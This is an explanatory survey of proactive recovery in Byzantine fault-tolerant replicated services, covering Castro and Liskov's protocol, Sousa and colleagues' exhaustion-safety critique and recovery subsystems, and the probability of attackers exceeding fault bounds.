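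The average of 6Δ holds if both leaders are honest when the view starts and a new corruption needs Δ to take effect. If some replicas may already be corrupt and the protocol draws the leaders at random as each view starts, the bound rises to 13.5Δ. If corruption takes effect immediately, the protocol keeps finalizing blocks, but Abraham and colleagues do not prove a bound on the average delay.

The paper also simulates 100 replicas in which each leader has a 1 per cent chance of deliberately delaying its proposal by half a second to collect more transaction fees. Adding a second leader reduces the share of failed views from about 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, which is roughly the chance that two independent leaders stall together. The benefit would be smaller if leaders shared a cause of failure. The simulation doesn't include an attacker who moves crashes between replicas.

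This model needs fewer replicas than most of the Byzantine models, doesn't require any particular replica to stay up throughout a decision, and has an average delay that doesn't grow with n when c is fixed. It suits systems whose attackers can knock machines offline but rarely break into them. However, it allows at most f Byzantine replicas over the system's whole life, so it doesn't help against break-ins that accumulate over the years.

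## How does a replicated service clean its replicas without stopping?

Castro and Liskov designed their 2000 system to handle break-ins that accumulate over time. It uses the voting protocol they published a year earlier, in which four replicas tolerate one Byzantine fault even when messages arrive late. The new system also restarts each replica from clean software every few minutes.

A service must restart a replica without knowing whether it is healthy or captured. A captured replica's data and keys may be worthless, but wiping them from a healthy replica would make it faulty. If an attacker already held another replica, a service that tolerates one fault would then have two. Even after the restart, the attacker may still have messages prepared while the machine was captured and copies of its keys.

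### What stays out of the attacker's reach

The trusted base of each replica has three parts:

- A watchdog timer interrupts the machine at fixed intervals and hands control to a small recovery program. Nobody can change the interval without physical access to the machine.
- Read-only memory holds the recovery program and the public keys of the other replicas.
- A cryptographic coprocessor, a separate chip, holds the replica's private key. It signs and decrypts messages without revealing the key, and it adds a number to everything it signs, from a counter that never runs backwards.

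Earlier proactive designs, including Ostrovsky and Yung's, kept a machine's entire program in read-only memory. Castro and Liskov's design requires only the recovery program to be there. The read-only memory can also store a digest of the operating system and the service's code. A digest is a short string computed from data so that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same digest. If the code on the disk doesn't match its digest, the recovery program fetches a clean copy from the other replicas.

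In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, operators manually install a rebooted server's new public key on the other servers. Doing this every few minutes is impractical, so in the replicated service the coprocessor authenticates the restarted replica to the others. If an attacker gets physical access to a machine, administrators still have to recover it manually.

### Restarting without forgetting

Suppose the four replicas are A, B, C and D, and D's watchdog goes off. If D is the primary, it first sends the others a message to switch to the next primary, so that they don't wait for a timeout. A captured primary could send the same message at any time, but replacing a captured primary does no harm. The recovery program then saves D's data and its log of recent requests to disk, restarts the machine with clean software, and loads everything it saved.

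D now runs correct code on data that nobody has checked, and it goes back to processing requests almost at once. It doesn't wait for the data to be checked because waiting could stop the service. Suppose an attacker controls B and keeps it silent. The service needs three replicas to process any request, so it needs A, C and D. If D stayed out until its recovery was complete, the service couldn't process requests. The recovery couldn't finish either, because one of its steps is a request that the replicas have to process.

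D also cannot start with an empty memory. Suppose B, C and D have recorded a write, and the attacker captures B. If a later operation uses A, B and D, then D is the only correct replica among them that has the write. If D erases its copy, the service could lose data even though the attacker never controlled more than one machine.

D therefore has to be useful if it was healthy, without doing much harm if it was corrupt. The rest of the protocol limits what a corrupt D, or an attacker posing as D, can do.

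### Shutting out old keys

The replicas authenticate their messages with message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the recipient. Each pair of replicas has two keys, one for each direction, and the recipient chooses the key. An attacker who has controlled D knows all of D's keys, and so can pose as A when writing to D or as D when writing to A.

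D replaces the keys for its incoming messages right after the restart. It sends every other replica a new key, encrypted so that only the recipient can read it, and the coprocessor signs the whole message. D also discards the keys it shares with clients. The other replicas choose the keys for D's outgoing messages, and they replace those a little later, when they process D's recovery request.

While controlling D, the attacker may have made the coprocessor sign such key messages for later use. The counter makes them useless because they all carry lower numbers than the message D sends after the restart, and a replica rejects any key message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted from D.

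### Why messages must expire

New keys stop an attacker from forging a recovered replica's future messages, but messages sent before the recovery are still dangerous. Suppose a client waits for two matching replies because it assumes that at most one replica is faulty. An attacker who controls replica A sends the client a false reply and delays the honest ones. After A recovers, the attacker breaks into replica B and sends the same false reply. The client now has two matching false replies, even though at most one replica was faulty at any time. Signatures would not have helped, because A's coprocessor would have signed the false reply for whoever controlled A.

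Castro and Liskov call a sufficiently large set of matching messages a certificate. A certificate is safe only if it contains at most f messages from replicas that were faulty when they sent them. All replicas and clients therefore change their keys regularly, even when no replica is recovering. In the experiments, the replicas do so every 15 seconds. At each change, replicas and clients discard messages that aren't yet part of a complete certificate, and they then reject any message that arrives under the old keys. In the example, the client discards A's reply at its next key change, so it no longer has that reply when B's false reply arrives.

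Messages from honest senders expire too, so the senders have to resend them with new keys. The interval between key changes must therefore be much longer than the three message delays an exchange normally takes, or certificates might never be complete. With many clients, short intervals also require a lot of processing. Castro (2001) calculates in his doctoral thesis, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, that if 200 active clients changed their keys every 15 seconds, each replica would spend 20 per cent of its time processing the new keys, although the coprocessor could do that work.

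Expiry also removes a kind of proof that their 1999 protocol relied on. When replicas in that protocol changed to a new primary, they showed one another old signed messages to establish which requests the service had already put in order. Once messages can expire, a replica may hold a genuine message but be unable to prove to the others that it is genuine. In the new protocol, the replicas confirm to the new primary which reports they have received, and the primary uses a report only when at least f + 1 correct replicas can vouch for it.

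A protocol that doesn't need lasting proofs can use message authentication codes (MACs) instead of signatures on ordinary messages, and this made it unexpectedly faster. A MAC authenticates a message only to its recipient, who could have computed the same tag, but computers can produce one much faster than a signature. In Castro and Liskov's measurements, a request that did no work took 59 milliseconds with signatures and 0.43 milliseconds with MACs. On a file-system benchmark, the version with signatures took twelve times as long.

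### How much of the log to believe

If D was captured, its log may contain requests that never happened. To limit the damage, D estimates how far the service has progressed and discards everything beyond that point.

The replicas number all requests in order. In the experiments, each replica records a snapshot of the service's data, called a checkpoint, after every 128 requests. When 2f + 1 replicas report the same digest for a checkpoint, it becomes stable, and the replicas delete the older part of the log. The log covers at most 256 requests beyond the last stable checkpoint.

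D asks the others for the number of their latest checkpoint and of the latest request they have put in order. Suppose A and C answer 1,280 and 1,300, and D's own records agree. B, which is captured, claims to have reached checkpoint 12,800. D accepts a checkpoint number from one replica only if it passes two tests:

1. At least 2f other replicas report a checkpoint no higher than this one.
2. At least f other replicas report a latest request at least as high as this checkpoint.

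B's number passes the first test but fails the second, because no other replica has reached request 12,800. A's number passes both, so D uses 1,280. D then adds the log length, 256, and discards everything above 1,536.

A healthy D loses nothing by this, because the limit can't fall below D's own log. If D holds a stable checkpoint, at least two correct replicas have it too. The number D selects is at least as high as the checkpoints that three of the four replicas report, and any three replicas include at least one of those two.

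D sends no messages about requests above 1,536 until it has a correct stable checkpoint at that number or later, so if its memory is corrupt, it can spread errors only about requests up to 1,536.

### The recovery request

D next asks the service to record that D is recovering. The coprocessor signs this recovery request, and the replicas number it like any other request, say 1,410. Each of the other replicas sends out new keys when it executes the request, and from then on the attacker can no longer pose as D.

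The other replicas may already have accepted some forged messages. These can only concern requests up to 1,664, because the replicas' logs at the time extended 256 requests beyond checkpoint 1,408. D takes the higher of its two limits, 1,536 and 1,664, as its recovery point. Its recovery is complete when the checkpoint at 1,664 is stable, because that checkpoint covers every request that false messages from D or its impostor could concern. If no clients are active, the primary sends empty requests so that the service still reaches 1,664.

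A captured replica could keep the others busy by repeatedly requesting recovery, so they reject a request if they accepted one from the same replica recently, for instance within half a watchdog interval.

### Checking a gigabyte against one digest

D must still make sure its copy of the service's data is correct and current. Copying everything from another replica would be slow, and that replica might be the captured one. Castro and Liskov solve both problems with a tree of digests.

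The replicas divide the data into 4 KB pages and compute a digest of each page. Every 256 pages form a group with its own digest, which depends on the sum of its pages' digests. Groups form larger groups in the same way, up to a single root. One gigabyte makes about 262,000 pages, 1,024 groups, four larger groups and one root. When a page changes, a replica subtracts the old page digest from the group's sum and adds the new one, so it doesn't have to process the other 255 pages again.

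D first gets the root digest, which it accepts when f + 1 replicas agree on it. It can then fetch everything below the root from any single replica. If that replica sends false digests for the four larger groups, they won't produce the root digest, and D asks another replica. The same check works at each level down to the pages.

Suppose D missed a change to one page. It compares four digests and finds that one large group differs, then compares 256 digests inside that group, and then 256 more. These 516 comparisons identify the page to fetch. One replica sends the 4 KB page without a MAC, because D already has the correct digest to check it against.

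This search finds out-of-date pages, but it would miss a page that an intruder altered without changing its stored digest. D therefore has to read all its pages and recompute their digests, for the same reason that a server in Herzberg and colleagues' protocol has to recompute the check value for its share. D does this while waiting for replies from the other replicas. If it finds corrupt data, it can log how the data differ from the correct version, which may show administrators what the attacker did and which vulnerability to fix.

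Clients keep changing the data while D copies a checkpoint, and the other replicas may delete that checkpoint before D finishes. They then offer a newer one, which D accepts if f + 1 of them agree on it. Transfers ran at about 5 MB per second in the experiments. If clients changed data faster than that, D might never catch up. The service would then have to wait for D if another replica failed.

The method depends on the digest function. Castro and Liskov used MD5, but it has since become easy to construct two inputs with the same MD5 digest. A malicious client could store one of two such pages, and a captured replica could later send D the other, so a system built today would need a stronger function.

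Recovery also can't take back what an attacker has read, and one break-in is enough to copy all the data. Clients can encrypt the parts that the service doesn't need to interpret.

### Where the window comes from

The guarantee holds if at most f replicas become faulty within any window of length

T_v = 2T_k + T_r,

where T_k is the longest time between key changes and T_r is the longest time from the moment a replica becomes faulty until it has recovered. The formula follows from the requirement that no certificate contains more than f messages from faulty replicas.

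Because messages expire, those in one certificate can't be far apart in time. The maximum gap would be T_k, but during a change of primary a replica may accept a message because f + 1 others vouch for it, without checking the MAC itself. Castro and Liskov therefore allow a gap of 2T_k.

Suppose the keys change every 15 seconds and no fault lasts longer than three and a half minutes. The messages in a certificate were then all sent within a 30-second period, say from 12:00:00 to 12:00:30. Any replica that sent a false message was faulty at some point in that period, so it must have become faulty between 11:56:30 and 12:00:30, an interval of four minutes. If at most f replicas become faulty in any four minutes, the certificate contains false messages from at most f replicas.

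A replica that an attacker captures just after a recovery stays captured until its next recovery is complete, so T_r is roughly the interval between recoveries. In Castro and Liskov's experiments, each replica recovered every 1, 3.5 or 10 minutes. Adding two 15-second key intervals gives their reported windows of 1.5, 4 and 10.5 minutes.

These windows are minimums, and a fault can last somewhat longer than one interval. If an attacker breaks in right after the reboot, while the replica is still checking its data, the replica stays faulty for the rest of the check and then for another full interval. With a gigabyte of data, the rest of the check could add more than a minute and a half. An attacker who slows recovery can lengthen T_r further, although the other replicas can time each recovery and alert an administrator.

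The window also explains why 3f + 1 replicas are enough here, when most models with moving faults need 4f + 1 or more. Those models count only the machines the attacker controls at a given moment, so they need extra machines to make up for the ones the attacker has just left. Castro and Liskov count a replica as faulty until it has fully recovered. An attacker who moves from replica A to replica B before A has recovered therefore accounts for two faults, and a service that expects this needs f = 2, which means seven replicas.

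### Taking turns

If all four replicas restarted together, the service would stop without any attack. At most f of them therefore recover at a time. It takes four turns to get through 3f + 1 replicas in groups of f, whether that means four replicas one by one or seven replicas in pairs. The interval between one replica's recoveries is

T_w = 4 × s × R_n,

where R_n is the time a healthy replica needs to recover under normal load and s is a safety factor slightly above 1. A recovery that takes 42.59 seconds needs an interval of at least 170 seconds, and Castro and Liskov chose 210. For a recovery of 143.68 seconds, the minimum is 575 seconds and they chose 600.

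Rebooting replicas one at a time keeps the service running as long as all the others work. In a service with four replicas, A, B, C and D, if an attacker keeps B silent while D is rebooting, only A and C are left, and the service has to wait until D is back. Extra replicas would avoid this wait. The service gives no wrong answers while it waits.

### The file-system experiment

Castro and Liskov tested recovery on a replicated version of NFS, a widely used system for sharing files over a network. Four replicas ran on 600 MHz Pentium III workstations with 512 MB of memory each. To imitate software development, a client created directories, copied source code, read all the files and compiled them. One version of this workload used 205 MB of storage and the other used 1 GB.

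| Storage | Simulated reboot | Longest recovery | Each replica recovers every | Window | Time without recoveries | Time with recoveries | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB | 1 s | 13.3 s | 1 min | 1.5 min | 381.3 s | 482.4 s | 27% |
| 205 MB | 30 s | 42.59 s | 3.5 min | 4 min | 381.3 s | 443.5 s | 16% |
| 1 GB | 30 s | 143.68 s | 10 min | 10.5 min | 2,202.9 s | 2,257.8 s | 2% |

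Most of the 42.59-second recovery went on ordinary work: the reboot took 30 seconds, checking and fetching data 9.3, and saving the replica's state 2.8. New keys, the estimate of the log, the recovery request and reloading the log took 0.36 seconds altogether. With 1 GB of data, checking and fetching took 107 seconds. Computing the digests accounts for only about 19 of those seconds, at the 72 microseconds per page that Castro and Liskov measured separately. The replica probably spent most of the rest reading from disk, because the data didn't fit in memory. They suggest keeping a recent copy of the data on a write-protected disk, so that a recovering replica has to check only the pages that have changed since.

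The service barely slowed down, mainly because only one replica was recovering at a time and changes of primary were quick. In a separate test, where half of the client's requests were writes, a change of primary took 7 milliseconds on average. Each recovery of the larger store took more than three times as long as with 205 MB, but the slowdown was only 2 per cent because each replica recovered just once every ten minutes.

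With a four-minute window, the replicated service took 34 per cent longer than the ordinary, unreplicated NFS in Linux on the smaller workload. The comparison is a little unfair to the replicated service, because the Linux version confirmed changes without first making sure they were safely stored, which violates the NFS standard.

These figures measure the overhead of recovery but not its resistance to attack, because Castro and Liskov simulated the watchdog, coprocessor and read-only memory in software, which an intruder on the machine could have switched off. They simulated a reboot by making the replica sleep for 1 or 30 seconds and then reread its data from disk. The 30-second figure is realistic, since a project that started Linux directly from a PC's firmware reported 35 seconds at the time, nearly all of it spent on startup scripts. The 1-second figure was a projection for a machine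 that could do without most of those scripts.

The replicas in the experiment were also healthy, so they had little to repair. At 5 MB per second, a replica whose whole gigabyte was corrupt would need about 205 seconds just to fetch a new copy. Its turn lasts only 150 seconds, so the next replica would start recovering before the first had finished. Castro and Liskov acknowledge this in their conclusion, claiming a window of a few minutes only if the attacker hasn't corrupted the replicas' data. In his thesis, Castro lists tests with deliberately injected faults as future work. His formal safety proof covers an earlier version of the protocol without recovery, and the argument for the window, though careful, is informal.

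### Voting without recovery

A system can use Castro and Liskov's voting protocol without their recovery mechanism. Chotkan, Nasrulin and colleagues run a version of the protocol between distant data centres, for services such as blockchains, in *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication* (2026). They assume a static adversary that controls up to f replicas, so the limit of f faults covers the system's whole lifetime instead of resetting with each time window.

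Their system, Beware, does change over time, but to stay fast. Network delays vary, by about 20 per cent within a day between Sydney and Dubai, for example, so the replicas measure them and periodically decide which of them should lead and how much each vote should count. Well-connected replicas can then reach decisions without waiting for slow ones. Captured replicas can report false delays, or behave well until their votes carry a lot of weight and then delay the service. Beware filters out suspicious reports and learns from the speed that earlier arrangements achieved. This reduced the time to reach a decision by up to 45 per cent compared with previous methods.

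Giving a captured replica fewer votes reduces the harm it can do, but the attacker still controls the machine, so captured replicas can accumulate over the years.

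## Can an attacker defeat recovery by slowing it down?

Castro and Liskov's four-minute window of vulnerability holds only if every recovery starts and finishes on time. An attacker who can't break into replicas any faster may still be able to slow down their recovery. If a recovery takes a day instead of a few minutes, the attacker has a day to capture more than f replicas. In *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?*, Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2005) argued that proactive recovery has this weakness whenever the recovery itself is asynchronous.

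### Execution time and exhaustion time

The execution time of a run is how long the run lasts. Its exhaustion time is how long it takes, from the start of the run, for the number of faulty components to exceed the fault bound. A system is exhaustion-safe if the execution time is shorter than the exhaustion time in every possible run, so that no run ever exceeds the fault bound.

The four-replica service whose attacker captures one replica a year is therefore exhaustion-safe only if every run ends before the second break-in. The service may still work correctly during a longer run if the attacker never uses the captured replicas.

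Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006), in *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, prove that no asynchronous system is exhaustion-safe if its exhaustion time has an upper limit. Suppose the attacker always exceeds the fault bound within two years. An exhaustion-safe system would have to finish every run within two years. But in an asynchronous system, computers and messages may be arbitrarily slow, so there is no limit on how long a run can last. If a run lasts longer than two years, the attacker exceeds the bound before it ends.

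Sousa and colleagues also show that the same argument applies to a synchronous system meant to run forever, so a long life is enough to cause the problem. Asynchrony makes it worse because even a short job may take a long time, and because nobody can guarantee that a periodic recovery will happen in time to postpone exhaustion. The older proofs for asynchronous systems still hold, but they only cover runs with at most f faults. The new result is that an asynchronous system can't guarantee it will stay within that limit.

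Asynchronous systems have nevertheless worked well for years. Sousa and colleagues explain that most faults in these systems were accidents, which happen at random, so a designer could estimate how many to expect and add enough spare machines. An attacker, however, can choose when faults happen and prolong the run.

This result differs from the best-known impossibility theorem about asynchronous systems. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous network if even one computer may crash. Their theorem concerns only agreement, and it applies even when the number of faults stays within the bound. Designers can get around it with failure detectors, components that report crashed computers and rely on some timing assumptions. Exhaustion is a problem for any task, including storing a secret, which may need no agreement. Failure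 detectors don't solve it, because a system that can reach agreement may still run long enough for an attacker to capture f + 1 machines.

### The attack on CODEX

CODEX, the Cornell Data Exchange, is a secret-storage service that Marsh and Schneider published in 2004. It encrypts the secrets with a public key and splits the matching private key among at least 3f + 1 servers, so that any f + 1 shares recover it. The servers can refresh their shares as often as every few minutes, using APSS, the asynchronous protocol by Zhou and colleagues. Each server starts a refresh when its own timer goes off or when another server notifies it.

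Sousa (2007), in *Proactive Resilience*, describes an attack by two cooperating attackers. With four servers and f = 1, it works like this:

1. The first attacker breaks into server 1, slows its clock and leaves, then does the same to server 2. It doesn't copy any shares.
2. It cuts the connections between these two servers and the other two, so that no message can start a refresh.
3. The second attacker breaks into server 1, copies its share and leaves, then does the same to server 2. Neither server has refreshed its share in the meantime, so the two shares together reveal the private key.
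4. The attackers restore the connections.

The attackers can now decrypt the secrets stored on the servers they entered, and any new ones that clients send. Even if servers 3 and 4 have refreshed their shares, the two old shares still determine the same key. The attackers could also skip the second step by slowing all four clocks.

The attackers stay within CODEX's stated assumptions because they never control more than one server at a time and messages eventually get through again. Marsh and Schneider knew that a mobile adversary would succeed if it collected enough shares between two refreshes. They relied on short intervals to prevent this, but in their system the attacker can decide how long the interval is.

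Sousa argues that a server with a slow clock does not count as compromised, because clocks in an asynchronous system may run at any speed. This is debatable, but he uses it to extend the attack to COCA, an online certification authority that preceded CODEX. COCA also restores each server's code and data, and it assumes that an attacker compromises at most f servers between recoveries. Sousa argues that an attacker could slow the clocks a few at a time, over several such periods, without breaking this assumption.

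Slowing the clocks may not break COCA's assumption, but then stealing f + 1 shares between two recoveries does, however far apart the recoveries are. So the attack doesn't refute COCA's security argument. It does show that the assumption is of little use to an operator, who can't tell whether it allows one break-in per hour or one per year.

Sousa finds a similar gap in the asynchronous refresh protocol of Cachin and colleagues. In their formal model, each server measures time by sending messages to itself over the network, so the attacker controls when an epoch begins. But when they discuss how to build the system, they assume an external clock that intruders can't influence.

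### What remains of the objection to Castro and Liskov

Castro and Liskov's watchdog timer stops the CODEX attack, because an intruder can't slow the timer down. Sousa objects that the timer only starts a recovery. The rest of the recovery runs as an ordinary task and exchanges messages over the ordinary network, so it could take arbitrarily long. In the worst case, it never finishes, and the window of vulnerability lasts as long as the system.

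Sousa reports that Castro and Liskov admit they can't guarantee a limit on the window during a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overloads the network or the machines. They assume that from some unknown point on, messages arrive within a fixed time. Their service needs some assumption of this kind to guarantee progress. If a recovery takes too long, the other replicas can detect this and alert an administrator. Sousa replies that an attacker who can slow the clocks could prolong a recovery and hide the delay.

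This reply isn't very convincing. To hide a slow recovery of replica D, the attacker would have to slow the clocks of all the healthy replicas, since an alarm from any one of them would expose it. It would have to break into them in turn and make changes that survive each reboot. A designer can rule this out by adding the clock to the trusted base, as Herzberg and colleagues did. Sousa also suggests that an attacker could corrupt the part of the operating system that receives network messages, but Castro and Liskov's replicas restart with clean software before they exchange most of the recovery messages.

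Network delays are a more serious problem. The recovering replica can't finish without answers from the others, so an attacker who floods the network for a day can hold up the recovery for a day without tampering with any clock. The healthy replicas will detect the delay, but the service's safety then depends on how quickly an administrator responds. That may be acceptable for a bank with staff on call, but not for equipment that has to run unattended.

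In Castro and Liskov's earlier protocol, which has no recovery, late messages can delay an answer but never make it wrong. In their later system, which adds recovery, late messages can lengthen the window of vulnerability until more than f replicas are faulty, and clients may then get wrong answers. The later system is still safer against break-ins that accumulate over the years, but its correctness now depends on timing.

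### A separate subsystem for recovery

Sousa and colleagues propose dividing every machine into two parts. The service runs in one part, which may be asynchronous and which attackers may break into. The other part runs a small recovery module that belongs to the trusted base and has an accurate clock and a known limit on how long each operation takes. The module can be a separate circuit board or a protected area of the same computer. If the modules have to communicate during a recovery, they use a private network with a known maximum delay. Sousa and colleagues call this subsystem a wormhole.

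The schedule depends on three times. T_P is the longest time between the starts of two successive recoveries. T_π is the longest delay between the first and the last module to start the same recovery, and T_D is the longest time the recovery takes once all of them have started. The system is exhaustion-safe if

T_P + T_π + T_D < T_min,

where T_min is the shortest time in which the attacker can compromise f + 1 machines.

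To see why, suppose the left side adds up to ten minutes and f + 1 machines are compromised at noon. Every machine has been through a recovery since 11:50, so the attacker must have captured all f + 1 of them after that. But the attacker needs more than ten minutes to capture f + 1 machines, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't get faster as it captures more machines. It also assumes that the recovery modules never fail, although Sousa and colleagues explain how to allow for a limited number of crashes.

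This design still needs a timing assumption, but only for a small component that engineers can build and test, not for the whole network. T_min remains an estimate, and Sousa argues that no system of this kind can solve the problem of an attacker who is faster than expected.

Sousa and colleagues built a prototype for secret sharing on up to six 500 MHz Pentium III computers, running a real-time version of Linux and connected by a dedicated network. The modules refresh the shares by the method of Herzberg and colleagues. Intruders can't control the modules, so they don't have to check one another for cheating, which saves a lot of work. For each configuration, Sousa and colleagues timed 65,535 refreshes of a 1,024-bit secret. With six machines and f = 1, a refresh took 19 milliseconds on average and never more than 22.8. With f = 5, the average was 22.6 milliseconds and the maximum 27.4.

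They then calculated how often the modules would have to refresh the shares to stop two imaginary attackers, Hare, which steals a share every second, and Tortoise, which takes a minute per share. With f = 1, Hare needs two seconds to learn the secret, so the modules have to start a refresh every 1.9 seconds, which takes up 1.6 per cent of the time. Tortoise needs two minutes, and refreshing often enough to stop it takes up only 0.03 per cent of the time.

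These figures are too optimistic for a real break-in. The prototype treats a machine as recovered once its share has changed, but an intruder who is still on the machine can read the new share, because the service must be able to read it. If Hare stays on the first machine while it breaks into the second, it can read both new shares. The operator must therefore remove intruders as well as refresh the shares, and rebooting a machine to do this takes far longer than 30 milliseconds.

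For replicated services, Sousa's recovery module reboots the machine and restores damaged code from a local read-only medium, so the designer can set a time limit for each step. Castro and Liskov's recovery program instead fetches clean code from the other replicas. In Sousa's design, if the attacker has corrupted a replica's data, the replica still has to fetch a good copy from the others over the ordinary network, which may take any amount of time.

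Sousa counts a replica as correct once it runs clean code, and says that slow transfers can make the service unavailable but not unsafe. This overlooks data loss. An attacker who keeps blocking the transfers could corrupt the data of one replica after another until no good copy was left, without ever controlling more than f replicas at once. Castro and Liskov avoid this problem by counting a replica as faulty until its data are correct again, but then they can't guarantee when that will happen.

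The modules must also take turns, which requires synchronized clocks. Sousa suggests giving each module a GPS receiver. A cheaper option is to synchronize the clocks over the ordinary network and alert the administrator if they become too inaccurate. This option depends on a human response, which Sousa criticizes in Castro and Liskov's design.

### Six replicas instead of four

If an attacker keeps one of Castro and Liskov's four replicas silent while another recovers, the system may have to stop work until the recovery finishes. Sousa calculates how many replicas a service needs to avoid such interruptions when up to k replicas recover at once.

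The calculation is the same as for 3f + 1, except that more replicas may be missing. Up to f replicas may be silent because they are faulty and k more because they are recovering, so the service must be able to proceed with n − f − k. Any two groups of this size share at least

2(n − f − k) − n = n − 2f − 2k

members. This overlap must include a correct replica, so it needs at least f + 1 members, which gives

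n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

For f = k = 1, the service needs six replicas, and each operation uses four. Suppose a write reaches A, B, C and D. Later, A is recovering and B is slow, so a read uses C, D, E and F. Both C and D took part in the write, and at most one of them is faulty. With five replicas, each operation could use only three. A write might then reach A, B and C, and a read might use C, D and E. Only C would have taken part in both, and C may be faulty.

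Each recovering replica raises the required total by two because different replicas may be recovering during the write and the read. The rule for broadcasts, n > 3f + 2t, has the same form, where f is the number of machines sending false messages and t is the number that have crashed.

Letting more replicas recover at once requires more machines but shortens the cycle. For f = 1 and recoveries that take two and a half minutes, the figures are:

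| Replicas recovering at once (k) | Replicas needed | Turns to recover all of them | Shortest full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 15 min |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 min |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 min |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 7.5 min |

Raising k from 1 to 2 usually brings the largest gain. With f = 5, for example, adding two replicas cuts the number of turns from 18 to 10. In Sousa's simulations, services with only 3f + 1 replicas were unavailable for long periods in several realistic scenarios, especially when recoveries were slow or the attacker was nearly as strong as the design allowed.

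### Recovering a replica early

A captured replica can do a lot of damage before its scheduled recovery, for example by flooding the network. In *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues let the other replicas trigger its recovery early. Their design also keeps the regular schedule to deal with intruders who stay hidden until they attack.

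A replica can report another to the recovery modules as faulty or suspect. It reports a fault if it has proof, such as a forbidden message, and a suspicion if, for example, expected messages haven't arrived. The modules act only on reports from at least f + 1 replicas, so that the captured ones can't trigger a recovery on their own.

If f + 1 replicas report a definite fault, at least one of them is honest, and the module restarts the accused replica immediately. This doesn't reduce the number of working replicas, because the accused replica is already one of the f faulty ones. If some of the f + 1 reports are only suspicions, the accused replica may be healthy but overloaded. Restarting it immediately could leave too few working replicas, so the modules reserve the next free slot in the schedule for it. If the replica's regular turn comes first, they wait for that.

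These slots make the regular cycle longer. With four replicas and f = k = 1, the modules leave one free slot before each scheduled recovery. If a recovery takes at most 150 seconds, the cycle lasts 4 × 2 × 150 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, instead of the 10 minutes it would last without the free slots. An intruder who does nothing suspicious has one cycle plus one recovery to exceed the fault bound, which is now 22.5 minutes instead of 12.5.

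In *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues tested this scheme on a firewall for critical infrastructure such as power grids. Each firewall replica checks incoming messages against a security policy. When f + 1 replicas approve a message, the recovery modules sign it with a key that the replicas don't know, and the computers behind the firewall accept only signed messages.

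The firewall needs only 2f + k + 1 replicas, or four for f = k = 1. It checks each message independently of earlier ones, so the groups of replicas that approve successive messages don't have to overlap. When f replicas are faulty and k are recovering, f + 1 healthy ones are enough.

In 300 recoveries, restoring a replica took at most 146 seconds, nearly all of it spent copying and starting a clean 1.7 GB disk image. While a sender transmitted permitted traffic at 5 megabits per second, the recoveries reduced the firewall's throughput to 4.6 megabits per second at worst. The firewall also kept working when one replica had crashed and another was recovering.

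In another test, a captured replica began flooding the protected network at 90 megabits per second 50 seconds into the run. With scheduled recovery alone, throughput fell as low as 2.45 megabits per second, and the attack continued until the replica's scheduled recovery at 300 seconds. With early recovery, the other replicas detected the forbidden messages and the module restarted the captured replica almost immediately. Throughput fell to 3.67 megabits per second for one second and then returned to normal.

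Sousa and colleagues also flooded the firewall with forbidden traffic from outside. Up to 50 megabits per second had almost no effect, but above 70, delays rose sharply and the firewall could handle only about half of the 500 permitted messages per second. Early recovery can't stop such an attack, because the sender isn't one of the replicas.

These experiments show that early recovery limits the damage from an intruder who attacks openly, but they don't test whether an attacker can delay the recovery modules. In this prototype, the modules ran on ordinary Linux, separated from the service by the virtual-machine software Xen. The modules had priority over the service but no strict guarantee of finishing on time. Their private network also shared a physical switch with the network that the captured replica flooded.

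## How much safety does a shorter window buy, and when does it buy none?

Sousa and colleagues' guarantee requires a known minimum time that an attacker needs to compromise f + 1 replicas. Real break-ins rarely have such a minimum, since an intruder may take a year to find a way into a server or may guess its password on the first day. An operator can still estimate how often break-ins happen and use that rate to calculate the chance that an attacker will hold more than f replicas at once.

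### The arithmetic of cleaning

Suppose an attacker works on all n replicas at once, and each healthy replica is compromised at an average rate of λ per year, independently of the others. The operator cleans all the replicas together every T years. Within one interval, a replica is compromised with probability 1 − e^(−λT), which is close to λT when λT is small.

The attacker exceeds the fault bound if at least f + 1 replicas fall within the same interval. There are C(n, f + 1) ways to choose f + 1 replicas out of n, so the chance is about C(n, f + 1) × (λT)^(f+1). A year contains 1/T intervals, which makes the yearly chance about

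C(n, f + 1) × λ^(f+1) × T^f.

With f = 1, halving the interval halves the yearly chance of failure, because the chance in each interval falls to a quarter but there are twice as many intervals. With f = 2, halving the interval cuts the yearly chance to a quarter.

An illustrative service has four replicas, f = 1 and a rate of one break-in per replica per year. This is harsher than the earlier example, where the attacker compromised one replica a year in total. Without cleaning, the service survives the year only if at most one replica is compromised. The chance that none is compromised is 1.8 per cent and the chance that exactly one is compromised is 12.6 per cent, so the chance of failure is about 86 per cent. With weekly cleaning, the formula gives a failure chance of 6/52, or 11.5 per cent, and the exact calculation gives about 10 per cent. With daily cleaning, both give 1.6 per cent.

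The same calculation for other sizes gives these yearly chances of exceeding the bound:

| Replicas | No cleaning | Weekly cleaning | Daily cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (f = 0) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 4 (f = 1) | 86% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 7 (f = 2) | 93% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 10 (f = 3) | 97% | 0.13% | 0.0004% |

Over a year, adding replicas and cleaning machines lower the risk of compromise only when they are combined. Adding replicas without cleaning them raises the risk, because the attacker has more targets and the whole year to compromise them. Without cleaning, four replicas are safer than a single machine only for about the first three months. Cleaning a single machine shortens each intruder's stay but doesn't change the chance that someone gets in.

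### How far to trust the numbers

The yearly chance grows with λ to the power f + 1. If the true rate of break-ins is ten times the estimate, the chance is about 100 times higher with f = 1 and 1,000 times higher with f = 2, as long as the chance stays small. The larger systems in the table are therefore the most sensitive to errors in the estimated break-in rate.

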